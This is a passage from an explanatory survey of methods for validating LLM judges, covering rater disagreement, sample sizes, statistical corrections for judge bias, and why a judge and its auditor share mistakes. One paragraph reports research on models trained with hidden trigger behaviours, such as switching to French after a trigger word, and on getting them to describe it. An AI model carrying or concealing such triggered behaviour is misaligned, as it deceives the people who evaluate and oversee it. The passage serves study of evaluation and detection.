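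The loss grows when many answers are like this one. If ten raters split six to four in favor of HARMFUL on each of 100 answers, all 100 get a majority label of HARMFUL, while the average rater calls only 60 of them harmful. A judge that labels them all HARMFUL agrees with the majority every time and with an individual rater 60% of the time on average. Two raters agree only 47% of the time, because 21 of the 45 possible pairs chose the same label. The judge seems better than a human because it always picks the more popular label.

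The majority label is also unstable. If 60% of all potential raters would call the answer harmful, a panel of three would produce a "safe" majority 35% of the time.

### Clear cases and divided cases

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, recommend reporting a judge's agreement with humans separately for items humans are sure about and items they are unsure about. They used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which five people labelled each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They took the most common verdict from 20 runs of the judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

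| Items | Share of items | Alpha among humans | Alpha, judge with human majority | Percent agreement, judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five humans agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Elangovan and colleagues call the judge's apparent match with humans across all items an illusion. On clear items, the judge agrees with humans much less than humans agree with each other. It makes up the difference on divided items, where even random labels can score well by comparison. If two humans give opposite labels, they agree 0% of the time, while a coin flip agrees with each of them half the time.

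The comparison with humans is not quite fair to either side. Alpha is 1.00 in the second row because the researchers selected items on which the raters were unanimous, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them. The humans' alpha also compares individuals, whereas the judge is compared with a majority, which is less noisy. The judge's own results are more useful. It contradicted the majority on 11% of the unanimous items, and those verdicts are probably mistakes. It contradicted the majority on 39% of the items in the last row, but many of those verdicts may be defensible. An auditor of a safety judge should look first at the answers that every human called harmful and the judge passed.

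An overall agreement coefficient can also fail to show that a judge rarely uses part of the scale. On SummEval's coherence ratings, Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.49 with the median human score, not far below the alpha of 0.55 among the humans. But it never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, while the median human score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

### Comparing distributions

Instead of reducing the ten labels to a majority, researchers can keep the 60–40 split and compare it with the judge's split over repeated runs. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the human distribution, M the judge's distribution and Q the average of the two, it is:

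JS = ½ Σ P(c) log₂(P(c) / Q(c)) + ½ Σ M(c) log₂(M(c) / Q(c))

The sums run over the labels c. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. A judge that always answers HARMFUL scores 0.24 against the 60–40 split, and one that answers HARMFUL in 60% of its runs scores 0. The lower score is an improvement only if the human split is worth reproducing. If the four raters who said "safe" had missed the advice on hiding the app, a judge that matched the split would copy their mistake.

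The bigger obstacle is a lack of data. One data set has 100 raters per item, but most have only one label per item, according to *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), which trains judges to match human distributions. Elangovan and colleagues work around this by pooling all items with the same median or majority label and comparing the human and judge distributions for each pool, but differences can cancel out within a pool. Suppose the humans vote 10–0 for "harmful" on one answer and 6–4 for "harmful" on another. A judge that votes 6–4 for "harmful" on the first and 10–0 on the second would have the same pooled distribution, and so a divergence of 0, although it is wrong about how much the humans disagree on each answer.

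### When more than one label is acceptable

Even a full distribution of raters' labels leaves out important information, because each rater had to pick one label but may have considered several correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when an item lacks context or when the instructions leave a word like "toxic" undefined. Researchers can instead ask each rater for a response set, which contains every label the rater finds reasonable.

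The same forced choices can come from very different response sets:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "harmful" | 6 | 2 |
| Accept only "safe" | 4 | 0 |
| Accept both | 0 | 8, who split evenly when forced to choose |
| Forced choice | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 |
| Find "harmful" reasonable | 60% | 100% |
| Find "safe" reasonable | 40% | 80% |

If a platform removes any answer that at least 70% of raters could reasonably call harmful, it would remove this answer in the second case but not in the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, forced choices can't reveal the response sets, no matter how many are collected, unless the instructions cover every case in which more than one label seems right.

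Forced choices can also make the worse judge look better. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have one acceptable label and the other 40 can acceptably be labelled either safe or harmful. When forced to choose, human raters label those 40 safe. Judge X recognises every acceptable label but labels the 40 harmful when it has to choose. Judge Y labels them safe, as the humans do, but gets 10 of the other 60 wrong. On forced choices, X agrees with the humans on 60% of answers and Y on 90%. On response sets, which include every label a rater considers acceptable, X agrees on 100% and Y on 90%.

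Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks. In one task, rating the toxicity of online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges when they were compared by forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When they were compared by response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with the human raters' decisions. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and reports that the standard method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse.

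These figures depend on an assumption about how often a person who picked one label would also have accepted the other. The human raters had given only forced choices, while the models gave both forced choices and response sets, so the researchers tried a range of values taken from the models' behaviour. The results show how badly forced choices can mislead, but the size of the effect with real raters is still unknown.

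The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. If that isn't possible, researchers can collect response sets, though these demand more thought from raters. For data that already exist, the experiments suggest that collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items is almost as good as having response sets for the whole dataset. Someone still has to decide how to treat answers that are harmful on one reading and safe on another. Guerdan and colleagues want that to be the person who uses the judge, since a content filter and a benchmark may need different rules.

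### Criteria that change during grading

Writing complete instructions in advance is hard because people often discover their criteria by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this among nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants evaluated a model that extracted names from tweets, using a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggested criteria, generated automatic checks for those criteria and selected the checks that best matched the user's grades.

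Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how many outputs failed, both wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. One of the two also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

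Participants could also use the same words for different criteria. All nine had a criterion against hashtags in the extracted names. One participant meant that "#Nike" should produce nothing, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen wrote the same check for both, and it matched only the second participant's grades. An agreement score for that check would have depended on whose grades the researchers used.

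If a rater's criterion drifts during labeling, an accurate judge can look inaccurate. Suppose a rater labels 100 answers, relaxes the criterion after the first 40, and would now label 10 of those 40 differently. A judge that applies the final criterion perfectly agrees with only 90% of the recorded labels. Raters can avoid this by grading a trial batch, settling the wording, and then labeling the whole validation set from scratch under the final rule. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one political science task, agreement among the human raters more than doubled.

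Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare graders to courts that refine a legal standard case by case. But they studied only nine people in short sessions on one task, so they couldn't observe what happens after weeks of grading. It is also hard to tell whether a person who relaxes a criterion has understood the task better or has got used to the model's mistakes.

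Hamel Husain, who writes about testing AI products, recommends having a single expert answer one yes-or-no question about each output and explain every answer, as Willison (2024) reports in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*. One expert gives more consistent labels than several people would, and the written explanations make it easier to notice when the expert's criterion changes. But with only one rater, nobody can tell which labels other experts would dispute.

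### Labels that don't depend on opinion

For some questions, researchers can avoid human raters' errors and disagreements by using labels that a program can check. *JudgeBench* took difficult questions from university-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers. The researchers dropped questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. From the rest, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs. Because both answers came from the same model, a judge couldn't rely on differences in style. GPT-4o-mini also checked the answers, and the researchers discarded those on which it disagreed with the program, which were mostly correct answers in an unexpected format.

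Each judge was given every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. A judge that consistently picked an answer for some irrelevant reason would score about 50%, but one that chose at random each time would score only 25%. This explains how Claude 3 Haiku could score as low as 33%. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 81%. In 2026, Norman and colleagues measured 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro under a different scoring rule, which suggests that the original pairs are no longer hard for the best judges.

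Overall, the judges did about as well at grading answers as at solving the questions. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the answer pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both. The two scores differed much more within categories. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics (75%) than at solving it (59%). Judges also had particular trouble with answers they had written. On new pairs built from Claude's answers, Claude's judging accuracy fell to 45%.

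Objective labels also have limits. A program that checks only the final result will accept a correct answer reached through bad reasoning, and it can only be used where there is a result to check.

### Giving the judge a correct answer

Supplying the solution may help a judge that struggles to grade questions it can't solve. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. They had people label 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect, including responses to a difficult set of questions written for the study. A judge could agree closely with the human labels overall and still do poorly on the questions it couldn't answer itself.

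A correct reference answer written by a human reduced the problem. With high-quality references, the small Qwen2.5 7B agreed with the human labels better than GPT-4o did with model-written references. Having a human write the reference therefore helped more than using a stronger judge. It also takes less work than grading by hand, since one reference can be used to grade every model's answer to the same question. For the monitoring-app question, however, a reference answer would only give the judge its writer's view of what is acceptable.

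### Is agreement with humans the right target?

Critics of human labels argue that agreement becomes misleading once a judge is better than the raters. Suppose the human labels are right 80% of the time and there are two possible labels. Judge A is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the humans'. Judge B is right 85% of the time, and all its mistakes are on items the humans also got wrong. Judge A therefore agrees with the human labels on 77% of items and Judge B on 95%. A developer who selects for agreement will choose the worse judge, and training a judge on those labels would teach it to repeat the humans' mistakes.

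*JudgeBench* argues that crowd workers with limited time can't reliably check difficult proofs or code, and may prefer answers that are longer or merely sound plausible. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations may no longer be a reliable ground truth in some settings, and that judges trained on them inherit their biases. When a proof checker or a test can determine whether a mathematical or coding answer is correct, there is little reason to prefer a crowd worker's opinion.

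Many questions put to judges are about values, which no test can settle. *JudgeBench* ranks answers first by whether they follow the instructions, then by whether they are correct, and then by style. This order makes sense for exam questions, but for the request to read a partner's messages, it would favour accurate spying instructions over a refusal. Someone has to decide that preventing harm comes first, and being excellent at mathematics gives a judge no special authority to do so.

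*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) makes a similar argument about law. Language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and a judge model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. The disagreement alone doesn't show which side was wrong. But the paper describes legal decisions as acts of interpretation for which humans remain accountable, and that argument would still apply if the model graded more consistently than the examiners.

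Not every human label is authoritative. Crowd workers who misread the answer, or three graduate students who happen to share a view, don't speak for the people a safety policy affects. Many verdicts also mix facts with values. If a chatbot gives advice on hiding a monitoring app, an expert could test whether the advice would work, but whether the chatbot should give it is a question about values. A single label of "harmful" combines the two questions.

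Cao and colleagues offer some evidence that judges can handle the two parts separately. They left each judge's verdicts on individual attributes unchanged and used reference labels only to learn how much weight each attribute should have. Average agreement with the reference labels on new items rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The gain was 4 points without one data set in which style differences made the labels easy to predict. New weights can correct a judge's priorities, but not a mistaken verdict about whether the advice works.

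## How many human labels are needed, and how are a judge's errors corrected for?

About 200 human labels are enough to measure a judge's overall agreement with people to within four or five points. Measuring how many rare failures it misses can take thousands, unless researchers choose carefully which answers to label. The same labels can also correct a judge's reported rates. However, a judge can save only a limited amount of human work, especially with the newest models.

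### Sample size and rare categories

If a judge agrees with human labels on a share p of n randomly chosen answers, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). Halving the margin of error therefore takes four times as many labels. The table uses the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, and assumes that 5% of answers are harmful.

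| Random labels | Interval if agreement is 90% | Harmful answers in the sample | Interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 2 or 3 | 21% to 94% (2 of 3 caught) |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 10 | 49% to 94% (8 of 10 caught) |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 50 | 67% to 89% (40 of 50 caught) |

Researchers can use every label to measure agreement, but only those on harmful answers to measure recall. To measure a recall of 80% to within 5 points, they need about 246 harmful answers, which means labelling about 4,900 random answers if 5% are harmful. If a judge misses none of n harmful answers, its true miss rate could still be up to about 3/n, so a judge that catches 30 out of 30 could still miss one in ten.

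High agreement with human raters doesn't show that a judge has high recall, meaning that it finds most of the defective items. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models looked for defective items in BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence should be grammatical. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people. But they found only 9% to 20% of the defective pairs, while a single person found 47%. Only 5.5% of the pairs were defective, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 11 defective pairs.

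Researchers can find more of the rare cases by sampling according to the judge's verdict. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 answers, and people label 150 of the flagged answers and 150 of the passed ones. They find 120 harmful answers in the flagged group and 3 in the passed group. Scaled up to all 10,000 answers, the estimate is that the judge caught 240 harmful answers and missed 194, for a recall of 55%. But 3 out of 150 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 5.7%, or between 66 and 554 missed answers, so recall could be as low as 30% or as high as 78%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the large passed group, so most of the labels should go there, preferably to answers the judge is likely to have misjudged, such as those that scored just below the cutoff.

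Another option is to write examples of the rare cases. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to look for failures in its products' output, and at first only 0.6% of their flags (about 1 in 170) were real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how the company raised this precision to 49%, partly by counting a failure only if repeated runs of the judge all reported it. To check that the stricter judges still worked, the team tested them on a synthetic set of egregious failures, and all 21 judges caught every one. This shows that none of the judges had stopped flagging failures altogether, but it is much weaker evidence that they catch subtle failures, which a stricter judge is most likely to miss.

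Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable when researchers keep adding labels until the interval looks decisive. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 tasks and recalculated a 95% interval after every task. All the intervals contained the true success rate in only 53.5% of the evaluations. With a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checking, the figure was 99.5%. Researchers who don't want the wider interval can fix the number of labels in advance.

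### Labelling the disagreements

A second judge can help identify the answers most worth having a person label. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied how compressing language models affects their performance on financial tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Pro to judge answers to numerical questions. Claude Sonnet 5 regraded 3,000 answers without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts, and the two agreed on 91.6%. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 answers on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict.

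| | Share of the 3,000 answers | Answers labelled | DeepSeek matches the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 8.4% | 252 | about 60% |
| Judges agree | 91.6% | 252 | about 94% |

Half of the labelled answers were disagreements, compared with about one in twelve of all the answers. Simply pooling the two groups would give an agreement of about 77%, halfway between 60% and 94%. The correct method weights each group by its real share: 0.084 × 60% + 0.916 × 94% gives the 91.4% that Ye and colleagues report. (The 94% isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other figures.)

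This design is very efficient for comparing the two judges. When they give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the answers they disagree on. A random sample of 504 answers would have contained only about 42 disagreements, and a split of 25 to 17 in DeepSeek's favor could easily have been chance. The human actually sided with DeepSeek on about 150 disagreements and with Claude on about 100, which makes DeepSeek's advantage statistically significant, though small. Claude's weighted agreement with the human was 90.0%.

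The weighted figures also show why labeling only the disagreements isn't enough. DeepSeek differed from the human on 8.6% of the answers, or about 258 of the 3,000. The judges disagreed with each other on only about 100 of those. On the other 160 or so, Claude agreed with DeepSeek, and the human rejected both verdicts. A team that sent only the disagreements to a human would have missed about three fifths of DeepSeek's errors without knowing it, because the evidence for them comes entirely from the 252 agreements in the sample. The estimate of 160 is rough because it rests on about 15 labels, and the true number could be anywhere from 90 to 250.

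When the judges disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient. Ye and colleagues regraded everything with Claude, and scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every significant comparison between the compression methods' calibration data kept its direction.

Any sample that depends on the judge's verdicts needs this kind of weighting, including samples of numerical scores. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, seven for each combination of experimental condition and judge score. An item with the lowest possible score can't have been scored too high, so a sample with extra low scores makes the judge look harsh. The researchers corrected for the oversampling by weighting each image by one divided by its chance of selection. Without the weights, the estimate of the judge's bias was off by more than 0.38 points in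 one condition. The weighted estimate put the judge 0.067 points below the average human, and its bias didn't differ significantly between conditions.

### How many answers need several raters?

With a fixed budget, researchers can collect one label each for many answers or several labels each for fewer. Tests of whether a judge can replace a human rater require at least two human labels on some answers, because they compare the judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other.

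Suppose people label 1,000 answers, but only 5% of the answers are labeled by two people. Human agreement can then be estimated from only 50 answers. If the raters agree on 84% of these, the 95% interval runs from 72% to 92%, so a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time could be clearly worse than a human or clearly better. If two people label 25% of the answers and agree at the same rate, the interval narrows to 79% to 88%.

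According to SnipVote's AI-written summary of *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), validation with a 5% overlap led to the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time. It also failed to pick the best of ten judges 65% of the time, compared with 90% for a random choice. The summary describes an overlap of about 25% as a reasonable budget for judges that aren't borderline cases, and says that choosing the shared answers from the most informative groups, rather than at random, can halve the number of good judges wrongly rejected. These figures presumably depend on dataset size, since 5% of 20,000 answers would still be 1,000.

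### Validating the final label

Many studies combine several verdicts into one result. If a label depends on three verdicts that are each right 95% of the time and have independent errors, all three are right only 86% of the time. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) therefore had raters check the final labels that their results depend on rather than each step.

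The study compares two methods of getting a language model to describe a hidden behaviour it was trained to have, such as switching to French after a trigger word. One judge decides whether the description matches the real behaviour. If it doesn't, other verdicts determine whether the model made up a behaviour or only said something generic. By these labels, the model made up a behaviour in 59% of responses with the older method and 29% with the new one, a ratio of 2.03.

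Four people and two language models labelled a sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdict or the method. The sample contained extra responses from rare categories, so the researchers weighted each category by its share of the full data. The corrected rates were 51% and 40% according to the three volunteers, and 59% and 35% according to all six raters. The ratio between the two rates fell to between 1.27 and 1.67, depending on the raters. The new method therefore reduced made-up behaviours by between a fifth and two fifths, though Kutsyk and Zieliński still describe the reduction as roughly half. Their correction is also partial, because it keeps the judge's figure for how many descriptions failed to match, although the judge accepted about 25% more matches in the sample than the human majority did.

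The researchers also corrected the share of matching descriptions for seven hidden behaviours. The order of the two methods stayed the same for six. For the seventh, the new method's rate rose from 3% to 40%, overtaking the older method's, which rose from 9% to 15%. The jump is large because the judge had rejected 97% of the new method's descriptions, and raters checked only about seven of those. Changing the label on one of them would move the corrected rate by about 14 points. Weighting corrects for uneven sampling, but the estimate is still imprecise when the largest group has so few human labels.

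### Correcting a reported rate

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) note that a judge with 95% agreement can overrate one chatbot by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so only a gap of more than 10 points reliably shows which is better. They also scored ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Although 79% of those answers were right, the ranking differed considerably from the ranking under MMLU's own key. A model that is more accurate than the judge loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

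If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can work back from the reported rate to the true one. Let θ be the true share of correct answers and r the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrong answers at a rate of 1 − specificity, so:

r = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

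θ = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The share of answers that are actually correct is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 462 are correct, and the judge accepts 438 of them. It also accepts 162 of the 538 wrong ones, for a total of 600.

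The denominator measures how well the judge distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. It is zero for a judge that accepts both equally often, and no correction is then possible. If it is small, the formula magnifies any error in the inputs. The formula can also give an impossible result because of chance or a wrong specificity. For example, if this judge accepted only 25% of another chatbot's answers, the corrected rate would be −8%.

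*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting the uncorrected rate without a confidence interval. An interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. If the judge grades N answers and the validation set contains n₁ correct and n₀ wrong answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

[r(1 − r)/N + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

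Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The table applies this to the example, with 2,000 judged answers and a separate random validation set.

| Human labels | Approximate 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30% to 62% |
| 200 | 38% to 55% |
| 1,000 | 41% to 51% |
| Error rates known exactly | 43% to 49% |

The uncorrected rate has a narrow interval, 58% to 62%, that excludes the true value. With 50 labels, the corrected interval is so wide that it includes the uncorrected 60%. With 200 labels, the margin is 8.5 points, and having the judge grade an unlimited number of answers would reduce it only to 7.8. About 70% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, so in this example researchers would narrow the interval most by labelling more wrong answers.

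The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the chatbot's answers as on the validation set.

### Prediction-powered inference

With 200 random labels, researchers could also ignore the judge and report the share of answers that people accepted. The margin would be 6.9 points, smaller than the 8.5 points from the correction. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's errors, while prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence about the chatbot.

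Suppose again that the judge grades 2,000 answers, and people and the judge both grade another 200 drawn at random from the same source.

1. Calculate the judge's acceptance rate on the 2,000 answers: 60%.
2. Compare the judge with people on the 200. The people accept 88 (44%) and the judge accepts 118 (59%), so the judge is 15 points too generous.
3. Subtract this bias from the judge's rate on the 2,000: 60% − 15% = 45%.

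The estimate is one point higher than the 44% from the human labels alone. The judge accepted slightly fewer of the 200 answers than of the 2,000, which suggests that the 200 happened to be slightly worse than usual, and the method adjusts for this. As a formula:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

Here s̃ is the judge's verdict and s is the human label, each 1 if the answer was marked correct and 0 if it was marked wrong. The first sum runs over the N answers that only the judge graded, and the second over the n that people graded too. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the second term measures the bias and removes it. The estimate's variance is Var(s̃)/N + Var(s̃ − s)/n. The first part is small if N is large, and the second is small if the judge's error is nearly the same on every answer, as it is when the judge is nearly always right.

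If the judge is poor, the differences between verdicts and labels can vary more than the labels themselves, and the method does worse than using the labels alone. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the two estimates, with a weight λ on the prediction-powered one:

λ = Cov(s, s̃) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(s̃))

A judge whose verdicts don't correlate with the labels gets a weight of 0, so it doesn't make the estimate worse. In the example, λ is 0.61 and the final estimate is 44.6%. The next table compares the expected margins for each method, given the error rates above.

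| Method, with 200 random human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±8.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±5.4 points |

Without the judge, people would have to label about 330 answers instead of 200 to reach a margin of 5.4 points. The judge usefully reduces the amount of human labeling, but most of it is still needed.

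The older correction is still useful when the validation set isn't a random sample, for instance when researchers deliberately included more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers in the set then doesn't show how often the chatbot is wrong, but the judge's error rates may still hold. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes one intermediate method, which builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

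Prediction-powered inference can also work with targeted sampling, as long as researchers select answers at random and know each answer's chance of selection. In the version that Ameur and colleagues use, a statistical model predicts the human label from the judge's verdict and other features of the answer. If an answer had a 10% chance of selection, the gap between its human label and the prediction counts ten times. The ideal chance of selection is higher for answers whose labels are hard to predict. In their simulations, however, giving every answer the same chance produced a variance only about 8% above the ideal. Simple random sampling may therefore be good enough for estimating an overall rate, but it is a poor way to measure recall for a rare category.

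### A judge can at most halve the labels for a better model

Dorner and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can save much human labeling when the judge is no better than the model it grades. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, researchers need at least 1 − ρ² times as many labels as they would without a judge, so the judge can save at most a fraction ρ² of the labels, which is 44% in the example above.

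The theorem concerns a judge whose agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can save at most half of the labels. It makes several further assumptions:

- Verdicts and labels have only two values, such as correct and wrong.
- People label a uniform random sample of the answers.
- The estimate is unbiased, and it uses only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the questions.

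To see where the limit comes from, suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge agrees with the human labels on 90% of the answers. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the chatbot. At best, it rejects every wrong answer and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then rejects 20% of the answers, half of them correct, which makes ρ² 0.44. At worst, it accepts every answer, right or wrong, so its verdicts contain no information despite the 90% agreement.

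Dorner and colleagues present the condition as describing frontier models, which may be more capable than any available judge. On a safety test, it can also hold for a capable judge. If 98% of a chatbot's answers are safe, the limit applies to every judge that agrees with people on at most 98% of answers. A judge that catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 3% of all answers is excellent by most standards, but it can save at most 39% of the labels needed to estimate what share of this chatbot's answers are safe.

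In experiments on MMLU and on GPT-4's verdicts from MT-Bench, the possible reduction in human labels was usually well under half. It was greater only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges saved more labels when they gave a probability for each answer instead of a yes or no, but they still saved fewer than half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but better judges alone don't remove the limit, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

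A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues therefore expect larger savings on tasks that are much easier to check than to do, and for weaker models that companies use because they are cheap. Sampling different groups of answers separately might also help, but it rarely gained more than a factor of two in their tests.

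*The RAT* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that look up documents before answering a question. The researchers supplemented 200 human-labelled examples with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which often marked failures as successes. They conclude that a large volume of such verdicts can't replace even a modest number of human labels.

Reusing human labels from older models can further reduce the labelling needed. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) studied judges that accepted too many invalid outputs, a bias that voting can't remove if most of the judges share it. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by a research centre at the National University of Singapore, majority voting reduced the largest error in a model's estimated score only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges marked it invalid reduced the error to 2.8%. A regression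 that estimated the judges' biases from human labels for five models reduced it to 1.2%. Those labels took about 200 hours to produce, but they could be reused for new models. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers methods that measure the judge's bias afresh for each model. Reusing the labels does assume that the judges treat new models' outputs as they treated the old ones.

### Estimating the judge's bias and the model's quality together

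All these corrections were designed mainly for verdicts with two values. For scores on a scale, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, proposes a statistical model that estimates the judge's bias and the chatbots' quality at the same time. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the model with a researcher who has graded 100 answers from 1 to 10 and wants a judge to take over the grading. She also wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, is better.

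The model assumes that every score reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale. In its simplest form, the position is:

φ = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M

G is +1 if the judge gave the score and −1 if the human did. M is +1 for chatbot A and −1 for chatbot B. The gap between judge and human is therefore 2β₁, and the gap between the chatbots is 2β₂. A set of cutpoints c₁, c₂ and so on divides the hidden scale into the ten scores, and the chance of a score of j or lower follows from:

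log(P(score ≤ j) / P(score > j)) = cⱼ − φ

The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 8 to 9 can be harder than the step from 5 to 6. If 2β₁ is −0.8, the judge is stricter than the human, and an answer with a 50% chance of getting 7 or more from the human has a 31% chance of getting 7 or more from the judge.

Because the model is Bayesian, it returns a range of plausible values for each β, called a posterior distribution, instead of a single estimate. The researcher can see whether the range for the judge's bias excludes zero, and the range for the gap between the chatbots accounts for the uncertainty about the judge. She can also decide in advance how small a bias must be to count as negligible. Dubois and colleagues mention a common choice of ±0.18 on the hidden scale, which would change a probability of 50% to 46% or 54%. If the whole range for the bias lies within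 those bounds, she can treat judge and human as equally strict.

The simple form assumes the judge is equally strict with both chatbots. A judge that favours its own outputs breaks this assumption, so Dubois and colleagues add a term, β₃GM, which measures whether the judge's strictness depends on the chatbot. Estimating this term requires human scores for both chatbots. Further terms can capture a preference for long answers or differences between raters. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the same approach works for pass-or-fail verdicts and for counts of mistakes.

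A judge can be inaccurate even if its average bias is zero. If it scores half of the answers two points too high and the other half two points too low, β₁ will be close to zero. To detect this, the researcher has to add terms for individual answers, which require more data. The model also treats the human as another grader rather than as the truth, so it can estimate how far the judge differs from the human but not which of them is right. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data. They show that the method can recover biases the researchers built in, but not how well it works on real verdicts, whose biases may not fit any of the terms in the equation.

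## Why do a judge and its auditor make the same mistakes?

Language models tend to be wrong about the same things, even when different companies built them. An auditor therefore misses more of a judge's mistakes than it would if the two models' mistakes were independent. Researchers know much more about the size of this overlap than about its causes. Choosing an auditor from another company reduces the overlap only a little, but giving the models a trustworthy source to check against can help a great deal.

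### How often both models accept the same false claim

A person can look into an item when a judge and its auditor disagree, but nothing is flagged when both accept a false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and show what determines its rate.

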